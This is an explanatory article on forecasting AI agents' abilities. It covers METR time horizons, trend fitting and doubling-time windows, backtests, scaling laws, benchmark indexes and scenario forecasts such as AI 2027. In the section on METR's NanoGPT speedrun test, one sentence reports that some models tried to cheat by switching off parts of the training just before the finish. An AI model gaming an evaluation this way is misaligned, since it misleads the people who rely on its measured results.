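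OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose that METR's logistic curve also describes this work, and place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes. The odds of success in October were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer one. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, which gives a slope β of log₂ 1.58 ≈ 0.66. The 50% and 80% lengths follow from the slope:

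| Rates used | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| October, as reported | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| October, with 37% on the longer tasks | 2 h 6 min | 10 min |
| October, with 33% on the longer tasks | 2 h 19 min | 24 min |
| October, if one task in ten was impossible | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| March, as reported | 51 min | 13 min |

The first row agrees with Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because the calculation makes no allowance for impossible tasks. Still, OpenAI's data are consistent with an 80% length measured in minutes. The same data give a 50% length of over two hours, and the 80% length is far less certain than the 50% length. Moving one success rate by two percentage points changes the 80% length from 10 minutes to 24. By this calculation, the 50% length grew 2.6-fold between March and October while the 80% length barely changed, so a forecaster who used only the 80% figures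 would miss most of the improvement.

Errors in the estimated lengths make the 80% figure even less reliable. If the classifier labels some day-long tasks as half-hour tasks, agents will seem to fail at half-hour tasks more often than they do. This flattens the fitted curve and shortens the 80% length, even if the 50% length stays the same.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Naam compared the internal figures with a rule of thumb rather than with METR's measurements of the same models. The rule is that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, though Mythos Preview is an older model from another company.

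The two sets of times may also assume different people. METR's times come from skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in METR's own small experiment. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September report says only that it estimated the time "a human would take". If its classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would need, the internal task lengths should be multiplied by 5 to 18 before comparing them with METR's. That would reduce Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 to a factor of about two to eight. If the classifier assumes an ordinary skilled programmer, the correction is smaller and more of the gap remains.

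Missing context is another explanation. A benchmark task includes the information the agent needs, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's meeting or a decision that nobody wrote down. The maintainers in METR's experiment were fast largely because they had this kind of knowledge, so context and expert speed are mostly the same explanation, and a forecaster who corrected for both in full would count much of the effect twice.

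The way researchers choose which tasks to delegate could make the gap look too large. Having an agent attempt a task takes a researcher little effort, so it can make sense to delegate one with a 30% chance of success. A success rate that includes many such attempts understates how well the agent would do on an ordinary sample of tasks. But researchers probably don't delegate tasks they consider hopeless for the agent, which inflates the rate.

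Naam is right that an agent's benchmark horizon doesn't show what it will do with a researcher's task. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap is much less certain than 33 and 41 suggest, because the two sides use different tasks and different human times, and one side uses a prediction instead of a measurement. Outsiders also can't repeat the companies' analyses. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

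Agents can also be useful for jobs longer than their 80% length of 16 minutes. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae reports, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, but their preference is easy to explain. If an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks and the researcher does the rest by hand, delegating avoids an average of 0.46 × 180 ≈ 83 minutes of work per task. It saves time overall if giving instructions and checking the result take less than that. This calculation assumes that failures are visible and do no damage. TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and in the migration a failure could destroy the orders.

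### Comparing costs instead of times

METR has also proposed a measure in money, the expenditure horizon (described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*). It compares how much an agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents often make cheap gains quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve equally much, so the agent is the better choice below it and the person above it.

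METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

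The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and their own operation. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and $3,300 would pay a person for a gain of about 1.3%. METR estimates the total human effort in the contest at $250,000.

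These horizons depend heavily on what a 1% gain costs people, which METR calls very uncertain. For an agent that has stopped improving, the horizon is its total percentage gain multiplied by that cost. If a 1% gain really costs people $5,000, an agent that stalls at 1% has a horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500. The starting point matters too, because volunteers had found many of the easier improvements before the agents began.

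The measure gives credit for partial progress and includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. But the score is still based on time, so it doesn't solve the problem of measuring work that is hard to judge. Some models tried to cheat by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer read the agents' ideas and thought about 70% could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The test didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have done considerably better.

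METR let the agents work alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks, check the results and step in when an agent gets stuck. A person who uses an agent only where it helps should do better than either would alone, but METR previously found that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. Measuring the combined effect would require an experiment with the same researchers working with and without AI, which METR says would be very informative but hard to organise.

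## Forecasting by extending a trend over time

If the company postpones its migration by a year, a newer agent will attempt it. Nobody can test that agent yet, so a forecaster has to estimate its time horizon from those of earlier models, usually by drawing a line through them and extending it. Two people with the same data can make two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of 20 if they start the line at different dates.

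### Fitting the line

METR's trend, and most forecasts based on it, come from roughly these steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a record when they came out. The forecast is about the best models, and weaker ones would pull the line down. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, 11 of the 14 models that METR measured qualify.
2. Take the logarithm of each horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.
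3. Choose a window, which means deciding how far back the data should go.
4. Fit the line log₂ *h* = *a* + *t*/*D*, where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the release date and *D* is the doubling time.
5. Project it forward. A model that comes out *t* days after one with horizon *h*₀ should have a horizon of *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).
6. Give the forecast an interval that allows for errors in both the starting value and the slope.

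We can fit a trend line by hand to Lee's rounded time horizons, which are 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Counted in months from March 2023, the dates are 0, 21, 29 and 35, and the base-2 logarithms of the horizons in minutes are 2.0, 5.3, 7.5 and 9.5. The best-fitting line rises by 0.207 doublings a month, or one doubling every 4.8 months. Without GPT-4, the doubling time drops to 3.4 months. For September 2026, the line fitted to all four models predicts 22 hours and the line fitted to the last three predicts 48 hours.

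Four points are far too few for a serious forecast, but the example shows why the starting value matters. The line fitted to all four models is at 8 hours in February 2026, while the measured value for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. A forecaster who projects from the latest model assumes that its whole lead over the line is real. Some of that lead is probably luck, because a model is more likely to count as a record if its measured horizon happens to be too high.

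An error in the starting value multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while an error in the slope grows with time. If the two are independent, the variance of the forecast, measured in doublings, is

σ₀² + *t*² σ_b²,

where σ₀ is the error in log₂ *h*₀ and σ_b is the error in the slope, 1/*D*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours.

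### How far back to look

METR's doubling times depend on the window, and also on the suite:

| Published | Data | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 onwards, first suite | about 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards, both suites joined | 196 days | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards, first suite | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
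| January 2026 | 2024 onwards, first suite | 109 days | 10× |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |
| November 2026 | new suite | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The last row comes from Faisal, who doesn't say which window it covers.

A long window includes more models, so a single bad measurement matters less. But using one means assuming that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are still relevant to how fast reasoning models improve. The 2025 paper had already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, points out that only six models supported that estimate. Forecasters noticed the possible change of pace by looking at the chart, and anyone who picks the window after seeing the data can pick one that gives the forecast they want. It is safer to fix the window in advance or to publish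 forecasts from several windows.

The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 also shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. The new value lies within the old interval, but the change is more surprising than that interval suggests. METR explains that the interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

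The choice of window makes a moderate difference over short periods. After 210 days, the line with an 89-day doubling time is 2.4 times as high as the line with a 196-day doubling time, but after two years it is 22 times as high. The statistical error within one window has a much smaller effect. Over two years, a doubling time anywhere in the interval of 107 to 161 days changes the forecast by at most a factor of about two in either direction.

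### A backtest from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra

In a backtest, a forecasting method has to predict results that are already known, using only earlier data. METR published its January doubling times a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and GPT-6 Astra followed 210 days after that. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the 196-day line predicts

12 × 2^(210/196) ≈ 25 hours.

The 131-day line predicts 36 hours and the 89-day line predicts 62. Faisal gave a second-hand figure for Astra of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the 131-day line was 10% too low, the 89-day line was too high by a factor of about 1.6, and the other line was too low by about the same factor.

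This looks like a win for the middle window, but it depends on the starting value:

| Starting value | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 as measured, 12 h | 25 h | 36 h | 62 h |
| Opus 4.6 if it had been on a four-month trend, 8.5 h | 18 h | 26 h | 44 h |
| Opus 4.5 as measured, 5 h 20 min, 283 days before Astra | 15 h | 24 h | 48 h |

From either of the lower starting values, the 89-day line comes closest. The 196-day line is too low from all three.

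The intervals are also too wide to show which prediction is best. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and extending it along the 131-day line gives 15 to 200 hours for Astra. Error in the slope alone gives 30 to 47 hours, so it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty over seven months. All three predictions from the 12-hour start fall well within the 15 to 200 hour range.

The change of suite weakens the test further. METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, but the 40-hour figure comes from the suite in Kinniment and colleagues' November update. When METR last changed suites, in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 35%. If the November suite had raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, to 18.6 hours, the doubling time to reach 40 hours would be 190 days. If it had lowered the horizon by 35%, to 7.8 hours, the doubling time would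 be 89 days. Changes no larger than January's could therefore make either the slowest or the fastest window look right. A proper comparison would require measuring both models on the same tasks.

Trend forecasts can also fail badly when the pace of progress changes, even if they use years of data. The forecast for tasks done without written reasoning used data from 2019 to April 2026 and implied that the time horizon doubled roughly once a year, but Astra passed the level forecast for 2028 within five months of the end of the data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* mentions that AISI, testing mathematics alone, estimated a time horizon of 30 minutes, the level forecast for the end of the decade.

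### Straight or curved

A straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doublings get shorter. Suppose that the first takes *D* days and each one after it takes a fraction *r* less than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

*D* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) / *r*.

This never exceeds *D*/*r*, however large *n* becomes. With *D* = 110 days and *r* = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,100 days, or about three years. With *r* = 5%, this takes about six years.

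An infinite horizon means only that the model's success rate never falls to half, however long the task. An agent that reliably repairs its mistakes could have one, because its chance of being on a correct path would level off instead of shrinking with every step. Something similar could happen if a two-month project requires almost no skills beyond those for a one-month project. But METR's human testers could also repair mistakes, and their horizon on its tasks was still about an hour and a half, so an agent would need to be considerably more dependable than they were.

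The other argument for a curve is that each generation arrives sooner if models help to build their successors. Rodriguez describes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly for this reason. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that at the pace of early 2026, models would have a time horizon of about six months by early 2028. Its author thinks this would probably let AI companies double the speed of their research, and that the curve would bend upwards from there.

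The data aren't yet enough to tell whether the trend is a straight line or a curve. When METR combined the old and new measurements, a straight line fitted slightly less well than before, which weakly suggests a bend. A curve with *r* = 10% grows 14-fold in its first year, compared with 10-fold for a straight line with the same first doubling, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. After two years, the curve has grown about 1,300-fold and the line 100-fold. From a start of 40 hours, the line reaches about two working years and the curve about 26. The forecasts differ clearly only once models can do tasks far longer than any that evaluators have timed people on.

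*METR Time Horizons* nevertheless expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth since 2024 to a large increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which was easy to expand while it took up a small share of a developer's total. Once it takes up a large share, developers can't easily increase it tenfold again. By the post's calculation, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old seven-month trend would have, even if the old pace then returned. Later milestones would therefore arrive later than if the fast growth had continued, but still about two years earlier than on the old trend.

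A fitted trend reacts slowly to change, so the doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not rule out this forecast. Suppose that horizons doubled every 3.5 months from January 2024 to December 2025, then every seven months, and that new records came at even intervals. A line fitted in November 2026 to all the records since January 2024 would still show a doubling time of about four months. To detect a slowdown, a forecaster has to compare the newest models with the ones just before them, and the measurements of these models are the noisiest. The growth from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for Astra implies a doubling every 121 days, which is much faster than the old trend, although the change of suite makes the comparison uncertain.

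Commenters on the post thought that growth in the 80% horizon had slowed to its earlier rate after o3. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, even though its 50% horizon was well above trend. One commenter suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% values, and another said that some of METR's staff thought so too. The apparent slowdown didn't last. On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, about nine times the 27 minutes that METR had estimated for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Neither value is precise enough to support a new trend.

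### Extending the trend to other work

The 2025 paper forecast that, if its results applied to real software work, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, they would need only two more doublings and, at the November pace, would get there by about April 2027.

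Second Thoughts objects that many readers ignored the "if" and read the paper as predicting AI that could replace most workers. METR had scored its longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16, and the trend was fairly similar for tidier and messier tasks. But the average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR therefore found the similarity only within the tidier half of the scale. Second Thoughts adds that different skills may improve at different rates, just as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors.

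If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a fixed factor, the lag would only delay a forecast. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is just seven doublings, or about two years at the November pace. But he argues that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's published success rates give this some support. By the rough calculation in the previous section, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents completed half the time rose from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. If this rate and the November pace both continued, the gap would double each year. Changes in the tasks that researchers delegate could explain some of the difference between the two rates, so the five-month figure is less reliable than METR's.

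### Forecasts made by people

People can account for things that a fitted line ignores, such as new chips, a planned release or a test suite that is running out of tasks. In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had just reached 2 hours 42 minutes, METR's staff expected a 50% horizon of a little over 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to one rough summary of their predictions. They gave a 29% chance to 32 hours or more. A reader objected that this was far above trend, since the horizons of the most recent models had been doubling only every seven months. Early in 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out, one METR employee settled on a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

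If 40 hours is right for Astra, these forecasts were too low, though closer than the reader's trend, which would have reached about 10 hours. Extending the 196-day line from Opus 4.5 gives 22 hours for that date, close to the employee's median, while the 131-day line gives 45 hours.

The Brier score is the usual measure for a forecast of whether something will happen. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 29% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.50, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A single bad score proves little, because events with a 29% chance should happen 29% of the time. Checking whether forecasters are well calibrated requires many forecasts on separate questions, since ten people's predictions of the same horizon all depend on one outcome.

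Forecasts of a quantity need a score that takes the whole range into account. One option is to score each percentile separately. If *q* is the forecast for percentile τ and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* is higher than *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it is lower.

For time horizons, *y* and *q* should be logarithms, so that a median of half the true value incurs the same penalty as a median of double. If the outcome is 40 hours, the METR employee's percentiles of 15, 24 and 40 hours incur penalties of 0.28, 0.37 and 0, or 0.65 in total. A forecaster with a median of exactly 40 hours but a range of 10 to 160 hours would do worse, with a total of 0.80. A narrow range scores better than a wide one as long as the outcome isn't far outside it.

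Forecasting from a trend works only if the question specifies which measurement will count. METR's staff knew that they might have too few long tasks to report any figure for the end of 2026. A question about "METR's time horizon" therefore needs rules for what happens if METR reports no value, reports only a lower bound such as "at least 16 hours", or changes its task suite.

The best-known forecasts that use time horizons come from the AI Futures Project, a group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Witkin notes that the group has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, as summarised by one of the contributors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly accelerate AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that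 year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Kokotajlo's team considered 2027 the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, but some members expected it later.

In January 2026 the group pushed its forecast for autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and predicted superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. By November he had reversed himself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

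The choice of doubling time alone can move a forecast date by years, which may be why these revisions look erratic. If autonomous coding required a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, reaching it from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 would take about 8.6 doublings. The 196-day line reaches that horizon in mid-2030, the 131-day line in December 2028 and the 89-day line in December 2027. The one-year threshold is only an illustration, and a forecaster who is also unsure of the threshold will have an even wider range of dates.

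A scenario is also hard to score because it contains many predictions. Astral Codex Ten says that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, got almost everything right, but lists several misses, such as a rise in AI propaganda that never came. The writer is a colleague of Kokotajlo's and was free to decide which misses mattered. *AI 2027* does badly on one measure and well on another. According to Naam, it predicted that agents would complete tasks of several months by late 2026, when METR's suite showed about a week. Two months is roughly 330 working hours, three doublings above a 40-hour week, which would put the scenario nearly a year too early. But according to Zvi, the speed-up in AI research that METR measured at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

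## Forecasting from training compute and from other test scores

A trend line needs only release dates, which stand in for everything that developers change from one model to the next. Developers usually choose the amount of training compute months before a model is ready, so a forecaster who knows the amount can use it instead of the date. A forecaster can also wait for the new model's scores on short, cheap tests and predict from them how it will do in a long operation. Either way, the forecaster needs a quantity that changes steadily between generations and determines how often a model succeeds.

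### From compute to loss, and from loss to success

The first candidate was training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of *q*, the loss on that token is −ln *q*, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that loss follows a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

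*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from many training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model was, because text is never fully predictable. The constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues give a predicted loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* calculations, so ten times the compute is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens, which lowers the predicted loss to 1.86.

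OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast from training compute. The company fitted a curve relating loss to training compute, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

But a company can't tell from a loss of 1.86 whether the model can move its database. The forecaster has to predict success from loss, which is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself. OpenAI managed it for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's pass rates from those of smaller models. The predictions were good except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the person knew at the time,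 larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained part of the difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model scores a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose it gives the right option 30%. It scores a point if the three wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. The probability of the right option tends to rise predictably with compute, but the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options, which is harder to predict.

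Success in a long operation is even less closely tied to loss. Loss is an average over every token, but a few decisions can determine the outcome, as a handful of moves did in Checker Jumping. A model could improve its average without getting better at those decisions. Errors also compound, so over 100 steps, an error of one percentage point in forecasting the reliability of each step can lead to an error of 24 points in forecasting success.

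Forecasts of combined scores are more accurate because some of the errors on individual tasks cancel out. In David Owen's analysis of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, training compute predicted the combined score well but not the scores on individual tasks (cited in Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute became a worse guide to ability with reasoning models, because they use extra compute when they answer, called inference compute, which the training total doesn't include. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 62.7% at maximum effort, with the same training compute in both runs. A forecast for a reasoning model therefore also has to specify the reasoning budget.

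The scaling law also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, because it describes only how well a model predicts text. The same amount of compute can produce very different gains in ability, depending on how a developer divides it between text prediction and reinforcement learning. Developers seldom publish their total compute, so this table uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks, and FLOP counts individual calculations.

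| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |

Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 with an estimated 7.6 times the compute, but its index value is three points lower. Epoch AI calls both compute estimates speculative, and the intervals around the two index values overlap, so Grok 4 may not be behind, but it should have been clearly ahead if compute were decisive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Compute works best as a predictor when a developer trains a series of models in the same way, which is how OpenAI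 used it for GPT-4.

Missing such a change in method can cause a large forecasting error. Epoch AI finds that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that assumed the slower pace would have been 16 points too low after two years, more than the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

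### A common factor behind many tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided new training runs by looking for patterns in the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number per model can summarise much of the data.

The statistical technique is principal component analysis. It searches for the weighted sum of scores that separates the models most. If *s*_b is a model's score on benchmark *b* and *w*_b is the weight for that benchmark, the model's common factor is

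*z* = Σ *w*_b *s*_b.

Pimpale and colleagues report that this first component explains around 80% of the variation in the scores. Ruan and colleagues used the first three components. To predict success on a new task, a forecaster fits an S-shaped curve, *y* = σ(*ez* + *f*), to the results of models that have already attempted it. The constants are *e* and *f*, and the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

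Ruan and colleagues report that this method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests in which models didn't act. That suggests that the ability to carry out longer tasks had mostly improved along with other abilities. But the remaining 20% of the variation matters for planning, because it would include cases where a model is unusually good or bad at long plans for its general level.

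The method also can't forecast the next generation's ability by itself, because it predicts a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones, and someone has to run those on the new model first. Forecasting any earlier also requires predicting the common factor.

### Ability minus difficulty

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is rare because old models disappear and old tests saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this problem with a method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. They give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

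score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The equation can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as scores from models between them link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to zero.

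The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, the expected score on ARC-AGI is

σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.97) ≈ 72%.

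If the best index value rises by 14 points a year, the same equation gives a forecast for each benchmark:

| Index | When, counting from a model at 150 | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | four months earlier | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | now | 59% | 72% |
| 157 | six months later | 72% | 92% |
| 164 | one year later | 82% | 98% |

After a year, ARC-AGI can hardly separate the best models, while WeirdML still can. The equation can also be used to estimate ability from a score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has an estimated ability of 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21 ≈ 150. If luck raised its score by five percentage points, the estimate would rise by 1.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same luck on WeirdML. Steep benchmarks near a model's level therefore give a more precise estimate of its ability, provided that their scores aren't noisier.

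The company could use the index to forecast a model's success on its own migration. Suppose it runs its rehearsal 20 times with a model that scores 150 on the index, which succeeds twice, and 20 times with a model that scores 155, which succeeds four times. The logarithm of the odds rises from ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the slope is 0.81/5 ≈ 0.16 per index point. A logistic curve with this slope predicts 74% success for a model that scores 170.

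That forecast is very sensitive to chance. It would be 99% if the models had happened to succeed one and five times, and 15% if each had succeeded three times. Low scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, where very different curves look alike. Ho and colleagues say they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models do well on them yet. The company would need more runs and more models, ideally including some that succeed about half the time.

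If no model has taken a test, there are no scores to fit a forecast to. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, examined whether a language model could predict scores from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and removed the dataset names and results from the descriptions. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score and 19.6 points for seven doctoral students who tried a sample. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder. A test designer could use such predictions to avoid building a test that is far too easy or too hard, but an error of 15 points is too large for most other decisions.

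### What one number hides

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model. Their equation underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and overestimated the scores of several Claude models on GeoBench, which involves images. The errors for Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Developers seem to aim for different strengths, so an index built mostly from other kinds of task can mislead a company that needs a model for software work.

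Separate indexes for each field help with this. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics probably contributed a good deal to its overall lead. The software values are the better guide for the migration, though Epoch AI will calculate a field's index from as few as two benchmarks.

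A model's index value can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and new results can move old values. One Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 mini at 142.0, and a later one lists it at 145.8. A forecaster who mixed values from the two tables could mistake the 3.8-point revision for progress.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch AI changed its uncertainty estimates in 2026. The current method produces a range of plausible values for each model and reports the mean with a 90% interval. The interval for o3 was 144.4 to 153.0 in an earlier table and 145.3 to 148.5 in a September table. Some of that narrowing may be a matter of definition, because GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet now fix the scale. These two models therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative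 to them.

### Six methods and a forecast for 2026

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict the scores of the best models. They started from either training compute or release date. From each, they predicted benchmark scores either directly or by first predicting a measure of general ability and then predicting the score from that. They tried two such measures, the common factor and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A lead of 100 Elo points means people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

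The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored only the predictions for record-setting models. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square error, which penalises large misses more than small ones):

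| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute on both indirect routes. A date has no effect on ability, but a record-setting model's date reflects better methods as well as more compute. Release date predicts the scores of models in general poorly, because developers keep releasing small ones. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, release date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for the common factor.

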